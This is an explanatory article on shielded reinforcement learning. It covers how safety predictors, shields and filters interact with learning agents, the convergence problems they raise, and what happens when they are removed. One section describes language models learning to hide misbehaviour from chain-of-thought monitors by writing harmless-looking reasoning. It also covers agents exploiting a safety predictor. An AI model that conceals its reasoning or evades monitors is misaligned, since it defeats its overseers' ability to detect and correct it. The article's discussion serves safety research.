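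They also suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early, while a person is still watching. Alternatively, the system could call for a person only when the agent enters an unfamiliar situation. This would save a lot of time, but the component that detects these situations would have to be as reliable as the Blocker was meant to be.

### Why a changing predictor breaks the convergence argument

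The convergence proofs apply only when the rule φ is fixed. If the predictor changes during training, the filtered environment's transition probabilities P(s′ | s, φₜ(s, a)) depend on the training step t. The agent then has no single set of correct action values to learn.

Agent and predictor can get stuck in a cycle. Suppose the predictor in the three-action example estimates danger from the last 100 executed actions and allows any action missing from that record. The agent still values the jump at 12, so it jumps and probably causes a catastrophe. The predictor then vetoes the jump, and the agent takes the shortcut. After 100 episodes, the jump has dropped out of the record, so the predictor allows it again. This causes roughly one catastrophe every 100 episodes until training ends. A permanent record of dangerous states, like the one Lipton and colleagues kept for their fear model, would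 prevent this cycle.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) explains what goes wrong in the convergence proof when the predictor estimates the safety of the agent's current policy. In the paper's design, this estimate limits the value the agent can give an action. If the safety estimate is fixed, the action values converge for the same reason as in the proof for a perfect filter. The safety estimate also converges for that reason if the policy is fixed.

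When the agent and predictor both change, the argument fails because a tiny update can change which action the agent chooses. If two actions have values of 10.00 and 9.99, a change of 0.02 can reverse their order. If only one of them leads to a safe future, the policy's safety changes abruptly. That changes the action values again, possibly by much more than 0.02.

The simplest fix is to freeze the predictor, which makes the convergence argument apply again but leaves the predictor's errors in place. A designer can also work in rounds, training the agent with a frozen predictor, then collecting new labels and retraining the predictor before freezing it again. Saunders and colleagues suggest several phases of human oversight because the agent's behavior shifts. Tabular Q-learning converges from any initial estimates, so retraining the predictor a finite number of times only delays convergence,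 provided that the conditions on step size and exploration still hold after the last change.

Another solution is to have the agent and predictor learn at very different speeds. If the predictor learns much more slowly, the agent can nearly finish adapting to it before it changes noticeably. Rao and colleagues instead update the safety estimate quickly and the agent slowly, so that the estimate stays accurate for the current policy. Their proof requires the ratio of the agent's step size to the predictor's to approach zero. Step sizes of n^−0.9 for the agent and n^−0.6 for the predictor satisfy this, where n is the number of updates. After a million updates, the agent's steps would be about 1.6% as large as the predictor's.

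For finite problems, the values provably converge to a set of optimal solutions under the safety constraint. In experiments with neural networks on continuous control tasks, the trained agents had almost no safety violations. This result covers behavior after training, so it does not show that the agents learned without accidents.

Whether the agent or the predictor should update faster depends on what the predictor estimates. If it estimates how safe the current policy is, its estimates become outdated when the policy changes, so it has to keep up with the agent. A predictor can change slowly or not at all if it estimates only the danger that would remain even if the agent acted as safely as possible from then on, because that danger doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

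The designer can also limit the predictor's changes, for example by making them smaller over time. However, the vetoes may keep changing even as the scores settle. If the veto threshold is 0.5 and an action's score approaches 0.5 from alternating sides, the predictor will keep switching between blocking and allowing the action. The designer can prevent this switching by using two thresholds. For example, the predictor could start vetoing an action when its score exceeds 0.55 and stop only when the score falls below 0.45.

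The updates themselves may also need a limit if the policy and the safety estimate depend on the same learned quantities. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* treats the safety estimate as a constant whenever it updates the policy, so the update can make safer actions more likely but cannot improve the agent's score by altering the estimate.

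### A table of past catastrophes

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, developed a shield that starts empty and can only grow. When an action proves catastrophic, their algorithm, ShieldPPO, stores the state and action in a table and masks that action whenever an agent returns to the same state. If the table rules out every action in a state, a default policy takes over.

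The shield guarantees that an agent never repeats a recorded mistake, whether its own or that of another agent sharing the table. It makes no false vetoes as long as the recorded actions were catastrophic. Because the table only grows, it can change only finitely many times in a finite environment. After the last change, the shield is fixed, so an algorithm that converges with a fixed shield also converges with this one.

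The guarantee does not cover first mistakes, so an environment with 1,000 catastrophic combinations of state and action could produce 1,000 catastrophes before the table was complete. Shperberg and colleagues also make three strong assumptions: the environment is discrete, the table fits in memory, and the agent learns immediately whether its last action was catastrophic.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. A car that enters an icy bend too fast may not crash until several seconds later, when no action can save it. If the table records only the final action before the crash, the agent can enter the bend too fast again and crash after a different final action. Shperberg and colleagues suggest finding the real mistake by running a simulator backward or by having experts investigate, as they do after aviation accidents.

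ShieldPPO was tested in a grid world where some tiles could turn to lava. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping into lava lost 1,000. About 94% of the episodes had no lava, but the lava could appear in about 2 × 10²⁵ arrangements. ShieldPPO quickly learned an optimal policy and never repeated a mistake. Every other algorithm repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes, and of these, only CPO consistently learned a good policy. Ordinary PPO mostly learned not to move, probably because it kept receiving the large penalty. Two versions of a risk-averse algorithm made even fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO, but only because they almost never moved.

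Ten agents that shared one table reached the optimal policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables. In a third experiment, only ShieldPPO learned to reach different goals on the same map.

These results favor the table partly because of the environment's design. The agents received only a label for the current arrangement and could not see the lava, so they could not apply what they learned about one arrangement to another. In most real tasks, similar dangers look similar, so a method that generalizes could avoid many first mistakes.

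A neural network trained on the recorded mistakes could generalize in this way and would also work with continuous states. However, it could veto safe actions and could allow a mistake that was in its training data. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the table and the network, using the table to prevent repeated mistakes and the network to detect new dangers.

### Shields with a learned safety critic

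A safety critic estimates the harm that will follow an action, much as an ordinary critic estimates future reward. In 2020, Recovery RL combined a safety critic with a learned backup policy that takes over when the agent's action is too risky. Goodall and Belardinelli describe Recovery RL as a predecessor of their method RECREG and note that it lacks explicit guarantees of safety, convergence and optimality.

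RECREG provides such guarantees for finite problems. It trains its backup policy to minimize the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, regardless of the task reward. The agent's learning therefore affects which data the backup policy receives, but not the correct safety estimates. Once the safety estimates settle and the shield's decisions stop changing, the agent faces a fixed environment again.

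RECREG's shield is safe from the start of training if the designer knows the transition probabilities. If RECREG has to estimate them from data, the guarantee is statistical. RECREG can also learn a safety critic without a model of the environment. The critic's estimates converge to the correct values, but early ones may be wrong.

*ProSh* (October 2025) also uses a critic that does not depend on the agent's current policy. The critic estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. As in the river example, the agent has a remaining risk budget, but the shield changes the probabilities of actions instead of blocking some of them. For example, the budget might be 0.5, with one action that has a reward and cost of 1 and another that has a reward and cost of 0. If the agent proposes the costly action with probability 0.9, its expected cost is 0.9. The shield replaces the agent's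 choice with the safe action 44% of the time, which lowers the expected cost to 0.5. A shield that blocked the costly action would reduce the reward to zero.

This depends on the critic's estimates being accurate. If the critic estimated the cost of the first action as 0.5 instead of 1, the shield would calculate an expected cost of 0.45 and leave the agent's choice unchanged, even though the true expected cost would be 0.9.

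The safety bound holds at every point during training, where Δ is the critic's largest error at that point. The paper's main theorem is looser than the version given earlier, because it allows the expected cost to exceed the starting budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), which is 10 for an error of 0.05 and γ = 0.99. The optimality guarantee applies only to deterministic environments and requires Δ to approach zero.

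*ProSh* cites the classical result that tabular Q-learning brings Δ to zero if the agent explores sufficiently. But the shield reduces exploration of actions whose estimated cost is too high. If the critic greatly overestimates the cost of a safe action, the agent may rarely take it and the error may last. To give the critic more varied data, the algorithm has the backup policy finish some of the episodes that the agent starts. The critic can then learn what happens when the backup policy takes over after the agent's actions, but only for actions the agent has taken.

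The researchers tested their algorithm on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each. They compared it with CPO; FOCOPS, which is similar to CPO; two methods that adjust a penalty during training; and PPO-Saute, a cautious method that also tracks a safety budget.

| Tasks | Cost limit | Cost under the shield | Reward under the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (run without exceeding a speed limit) | 10 | Within the limit throughout | Higher than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
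| Hopper (hop without exceeding a speed limit) | 10 | Within the limit throughout | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, lower than PPO-Saute |
| Circle, with two robots | 10 | Within the limit after a few steps | Similar to or very slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
| Goal, with two robots | 5 | Within the limit on average, but not when allowing for variation between runs | Lower than CPO and FOCOPS |

PPO-Saute was the only other method that was consistently safe, and it earned very little reward on the Goal tasks. The new shield balances safety and reward well, but the paper's statement that it was safe during training is a little too strong, because the Circle agents exceeded the cost limit at first, when the critic had the least data. With a critic error of only 0.05, the main theorem also allows an excess of 10, which equals the entire cost limit on four of the six tasks. The low costs are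 therefore probably due more to the critic's accuracy in the states the agent visited than to the worst-case guarantee.

*Guardian* (2025) addresses the shift from recorded data to live experience. In *Seaquest*, its value estimates were more stable than those of four alternatives, which is a useful sign, although stable estimates can still be wrong. It also did better on safety measures, including time to the first violation.

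### Keeping a monitor out of training

A designer can keep a second predictor out of training, so that it neither blocks actions nor affects the reward. The agent then gains nothing during training by evading it. If the agent learns to exploit the first predictor, the second may still detect this.

OpenAI recommends a similar separation for language models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, its September 2026 guidelines advise against showing automated graders a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Grading this reasoning could teach the model to evade monitoring, for example by writing harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

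In earlier training at OpenAI, some graders accidentally saw the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates a chance of about 3% that this taught the models to leave concerning goals out of their reasoning.

Even when the monitor is kept out of the reward, designers may end up selecting an agent whose misbehavior it cannot detect. This can happen if they discard every agent that triggers the monitor and keep training new ones until one does not.

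## Is the agent still safe when the predictor is removed?

The agent is usually not safe without the predictor unless the designer trains it for that. When the predictor vetoes an agent's proposed actions during training, the agent may never learn which of them are dangerous, and in most experiments it has many more accidents once the predictor is removed. Designers can reduce these accidents by penalizing the agent for vetoed proposals, phasing the predictor out gradually, or training the agent to imitate it.

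In the three-action example with the shortcut as the fallback, an agent that learns from its proposals values both the jump and the shortcut at 10. If it breaks ties at random, it proposes the jump half the time. This does no harm while the predictor is in place. Without the predictor, the agent jumps in half the episodes. Each jump has a 0.9 probability of catastrophe, so 45% of episodes end in catastrophe.

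Even if the predictor is unavailable in only 1% of episodes, this agent has a catastrophe in 0.45% of all episodes, so the probability of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 episodes is about 99%.

If the agent keeps learning without the predictor, its first jump earns 12, and from then on it prefers to jump. A 5-point penalty for each veto would have lowered the jump's value to 5, so the agent would choose the shortcut on its own. But it would keep doing so only if it stopped learning and exploring. With a step size of 0.1, 12 exploratory jumps would raise the jump's estimated value from 5 to just above 10.

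### *Snake* without the shield

In their *Snake* experiments, Könighofer and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and ran the current policy for 1,000 games without the shield. They compared agents trained without a shield, agents trained with one, and agents trained with one that also lost 100 points for each blocked action. In the last group, the algorithm updated the values of blocked actions even though the agent never executed them.

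The agents that had trained without a shield crashed least in these tests. This was true both for the cautious agent that mainly collected apples and for the riskier one that tried to cut off its opponent. The table shows the riskier agent's results after 270,000 training steps.

| Shield during training | Wins in 1,000 games without the shield | Average reward without the shield | Wins lost by removing the shield |
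|---|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 78.13 | 43 |
| Threshold 0.01, no penalty | 698 | 39.06 | 208 |
| Threshold 0.01, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 60.28 | 143 |
| Threshold 0.5, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 45.05 | 184 |

The four versions were almost equally good with the shield on, so the earlier results did not show the large difference in what the agents had learned. The penalty closed less than half of the gap between the agent trained under the strict shield and the one trained without a shield.

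Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty was hard to learn from because it applied to actions that might lead to a collision several moves later, while an unshielded agent is penalized when it collides. The size of the penalty may also have mattered. Under the strict shield, the agent could receive the same penalty for a corridor with a 2% risk as for certain death, so the penalties gave little information about which dangers were serious.

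The published results appear to come from one training run per setting, so it is uncertain which of the two penalized versions performs better. The comparison also favors the unshielded agent in one respect, because it had trained under the test conditions. It learned to avoid collisions by colliding during training, which is acceptable in *Snake* but not on a road. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield should stay in place after training.

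### Removing the shield gradually

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent copes better if they remove the shield gradually. Their agents moved around small grids and could see only part of each. In one task, an agent had to reach an exit while a faster robot, often out of sight, pursued it. The shield kept track of every state the agent might be in and allowed only actions that were safe in all of them. To compute the shield, the researchers had to know which transitions were possible, but not how likely each one was.

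One group of agents lost the shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes. For another, the probability that the shield would act fell gradually from 1 toward 0. The agents learned with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes, and each episode could contain at most one safety violation. The counts are averages over six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
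| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After 1,000 safe episodes, the agents that lost the shield abruptly had a violation in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. Gradual removal led to 100 times fewer violations after learning than abrupt removal. The low count during learning is weaker evidence, because the shield was still blocking some actions for part of that time.

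Unlike in *Snake*, even abrupt removal left the agents safer than if they had never had a shield, perhaps partly because they kept learning afterward, whereas the *Snake* agents were only tested. Rewards were also rare in these tasks, so an untrained agent without a shield learned little. In a maze with traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it survived and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it had successes to learn from.

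Gradually removing the predictor can teach the agent to avoid only the harms that the reward penalizes. In three of the six tasks, the reward included a 1,000-point penalty for failure. The reward in the three-action example has no penalty for the catastrophe, so the agent would learn to jump as soon as the predictor began to allow some jumps. If the reward subtracted 50 points for a catastrophe, an executed jump would be worth 12 − 45 = −33, and the agent would learn to prefer the shortcut, but only after executing some jumps.

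### Advantage-based intervention

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, a method that trains an agent to be safe on its own without letting it make dangerous mistakes. SAILR combines a rule for when to intervene with a modified version of the task in which an intervention is the worst thing that can happen to the agent.

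The rule uses an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the probability that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state if it takes action a in state s and a backup policy μ acts from then on. Later failures count for less, as later rewards do. The rule compares this risk with the risk of letting the backup policy act immediately:

Ā(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ).

The backup policy takes over if Ā(s, a), the risk of the proposed action minus the risk of the backup policy, exceeds a threshold η. Suppose η is 0.02. If the proposed action has a risk of 0.04 and the backup policy a risk of 0.01, the difference is 0.03 and the rule intervenes. If the risks are 0.91 and 0.90, the rule does not intervene, because the backup policy would barely reduce the risk. A predictor that vetoed every action with a risk above 0.02 would block every action in that state.

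When the rule intervenes, the backup policy steers the real robot to safety, but in the agent's training data the episode ends at the vetoed proposal with a reward of −1. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent that reaches an unsafe state receives 0 from then on, so the agent has more reason to avoid an intervention than an accident. In the three-action example, dividing the rewards by 12 gives 0.5 for the long route and 0.83 for the shortcut. Proposing the jump gives −1, so there is no tie, and the agent can learn this without ever jumping.

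The modified task is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard learning algorithm can solve it. The intervention rule must permit at least one action in every state, a property Wagener and colleagues call being partial. Otherwise the agent might learn to collect rewards on the way to a state where every action triggers an intervention, and nothing would rescue it there once the predictor was removed. The advantage-based rule meets this condition if η is not negative and the backup policy chooses from the same actions as the agent, because the least risky action is never riskier than the backup policy.

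### What the bounds guarantee

Let ε be the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best possible return in the modified task. Let π* be any policy we want to compare it with, and let P be the probability that π* would trigger an intervention, with later interventions counting for less. When the agent acts without the predictor, two bounds hold:

- return of π* − return of the agent ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε
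- agent's probability of failure ≤ Q̄₀ + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

Q̄₀ is the estimated risk of the backup policy at the start of an episode. σ, which accounts for errors in the risk estimates, is the most that an estimate may fall below the value implied by the estimates one step later.

The first bound follows from the maximum return an intervention can take away. In the modified task, π* loses return only if it triggers an intervention, and then it loses at most 1 point for the penalty and at most 1/(1 − γ) points of later reward. Its return therefore falls by at most 2P/(1 − γ). The trained agent's return in the modified task is at most ε below that of π*. Removing the predictor can only raise the agent's return, because the penalties disappear and no other reward is negative.

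The second bound holds because a policy that triggers an intervention receives −1, when it could have received at least 0 by choosing permitted actions from that point on. A policy within ε of the best return therefore triggers an intervention with probability at most ε. When it triggers none, removing the predictor doesn't change its behavior.

The first bound becomes weak if the best safe policy would often be interrupted. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The agent loses at most 0.2 points plus ε if P is 0.001, and at most 20 plus ε if P is 0.1. At P = 0.5 the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing. The agent can lose more from a wrong veto here than in the filtered environment, because it loses credit for everything that would have followed. In the filtered environment, it carries on after a veto and loses only the advantage of one action.

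The comparison policy can also be one that never triggers an intervention, which makes P zero. The agent is therefore always within ε of the best such policy, and how much it loses in practice depends on how good that policy is. If the predictor wrongly blocks the only doorway to the goal, the agent learns to avoid the doorway and still avoids it after the predictor is removed.

The second bound requires very accurate training. Since ε is measured in points of return, a policy within 1% of a maximum return of 100 can have an ε of 1, and a bound of 1 on a probability is useless. A larger penalty helps. Wagener and colleagues also prove a version of the safety bound that divides ε by the size of the penalty, so with a penalty of 100 points, an ε of 1 adds only 0.01 to the bound on the probability of failure. However, the larger penalty roughly doubles the term for interruptions in the performance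 bound, from 101P to 200P.

### A perfect training record and an unsafe agent

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first earned reward for driving fast around a circle but had to stay in an area smaller than the circle. Its backup policy was to brake. The second, a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. They compared SAILR with other methods, including CPO and one that adjusts a penalty during training.

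On the driving task, all three versions of SAILR had fewer violations during training than the other methods. They were also safer and earned more reward when they ran without the predictor. On the running task, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training and earned about as much reward as CPO afterwards.

One rule for the running robot checked only the predicted height after the proposed action. The robot had no violations while training with this rule, but it was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the rule was probably not partial, meaning the robot could reach positions where every action triggered an intervention. Rules that planned several steps ahead produced robots that were safe without them, but a designer who looked only at the training record would have had no reason to prefer those rules.

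### Removal tests from 2025 and 2026

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested removal more directly, using a simulated robot trained to reach a goal among obstacles. A filter based on a control barrier function corrected the robot's proposed velocities, and a penalty discouraged proposals that needed correction. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal in 1,000 random environments.

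| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the robot that had trained with only the filter did worse than one that had trained without any protection. As in *Snake*, this difference did not appear while the filter was on.

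The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. When tested without the filter, agents trained with both the penalty and the filter had a success rate 0.8 percentage points higher than those trained with the penalty alone, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement, the advantage grew to about 4 points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter more clearly helped by preventing violations during training.

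The researchers then trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, and ran it in the real world without the filter. It avoided obstacles even when its velocity commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs 0.3 meters high, while a robot trained without the filter or the penalty caught its feet on them. These demonstrations show that the method can work on real hardware, but without failure rates they don't show how reliably.

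A penalty may be less effective when the dangers are harder to avoid. Gadipudi and colleagues reimplemented this method for teams of robots that controlled their acceleration and so could not stop at once. Without the filter, single robots collided in 3–4% of episodes and teams of three in 23–67%. Their version used a different learning algorithm from the original, which may explain part of the difference.

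Their own method adds imitation of the filter. A filter prevents near-collisions, so the agent's training data contain few examples of how to get out of one. The algorithm therefore generates states in which robots are about to hit an obstacle or each other, computes the filter's action in each one, and trains the policy to copy it. No robot has to enter those states. The table shows collisions without the filter for policies trained with three robots, and for the same policies in teams of 16.

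| Training | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with the filter | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and imitation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Learning only from executed actions, and imitation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Imitation only | 0% | 2.0% |

Learning from executed actions removed most collisions in the situation the robots had trained for, but none in the larger teams, where imitating the filter did reduce collisions. Policies that only imitated the filter had the fewest collisions in teams of 16, but their robots reached 92.6% of their goals, compared with 99.6% for policies that also learned from reward.

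In theory, small errors in the imitation do not accumulate. Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly, and let h be its distance from an obstacle minus a safety margin. The filter lets h shrink at a rate of at most αh. If the policy exceeds this limit by at most ν, h never falls below −ν/α. With α equal to 1 per second and a margin of 0.1 meters, the robot can exceed the limit by any amount below 0.1 meters per second indefinitely without a collision. The bound is much weaker for robots that control only their acceleration, so the researchers rely on experiments for those.

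Robots that saw only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes in the settings they had trained for. This is strong evidence of safety, although the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 600 episodes. In 17 of 18 real flights with three to five small quadrotors and no filter, every quadrotor reached its goal without contact.

These results depend on a filter that is accurate even in states nobody has visited. Gadipudi and colleagues could calculate the correct response from the robots' positions and velocities. A learned predictor would also produce a response to an invented near-collision, but it may have been trained on few real ones, and the agent would copy any mistakes.

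### Should the predictor stay?

Some researchers think that the agent should never have to be safe on its own. Oh and colleagues argue that safety and performance can be learned separately, so the part of the system that learns the task need not deal with safety. Their theorem supports this for an agent and filter that are never separated, provided that the filter is perfect. *FAITH* applies the same principle with a learned filter. It adds no safety term to the task reward, so the policy does not have to trade performance against safety. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for competitive games, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation. The policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

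Others want an agent that can act alone because the predictor may not be available. Wagener and colleagues point out that the predictor may depend on planning too slow to run outside training. In Gadipudi and colleagues' experiments with a team of 20 robots, the joint filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, and needed every robot's state and proposed action. Each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds and needed no communication. Yang, Werner and colleagues note that noisy sensors make a filter hard to run on a real humanoid. Carr and colleagues want to be able to remove a shield that is too cautious, and add that an agent without one is easier to verify formally.

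The removal tests show that an agent trained only under vetoes should keep its predictor, and that other training can make an agent much safer alone. But a predictor can still help after such training. In the *CBF-RL* experiment, even the robot trained with both filter and penalty failed in 7.3% of environments without the filter and in 1.0% with it. In *Snake*, the agent trained without the shield won more games when the shield was added. If the predictor is available and practical to run, it is probably best to train the agent to be safe alone and keep the predictor anyway.

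The benefit of having both a trained agent and a predictor depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 steps and the predictor misses one danger in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 steps. But if the agent learned about danger from the predictor's vetoes, most of its remaining dangerous proposals may be ones that the predictor misses, and dangerous actions could get through close to once in 1,000 steps.
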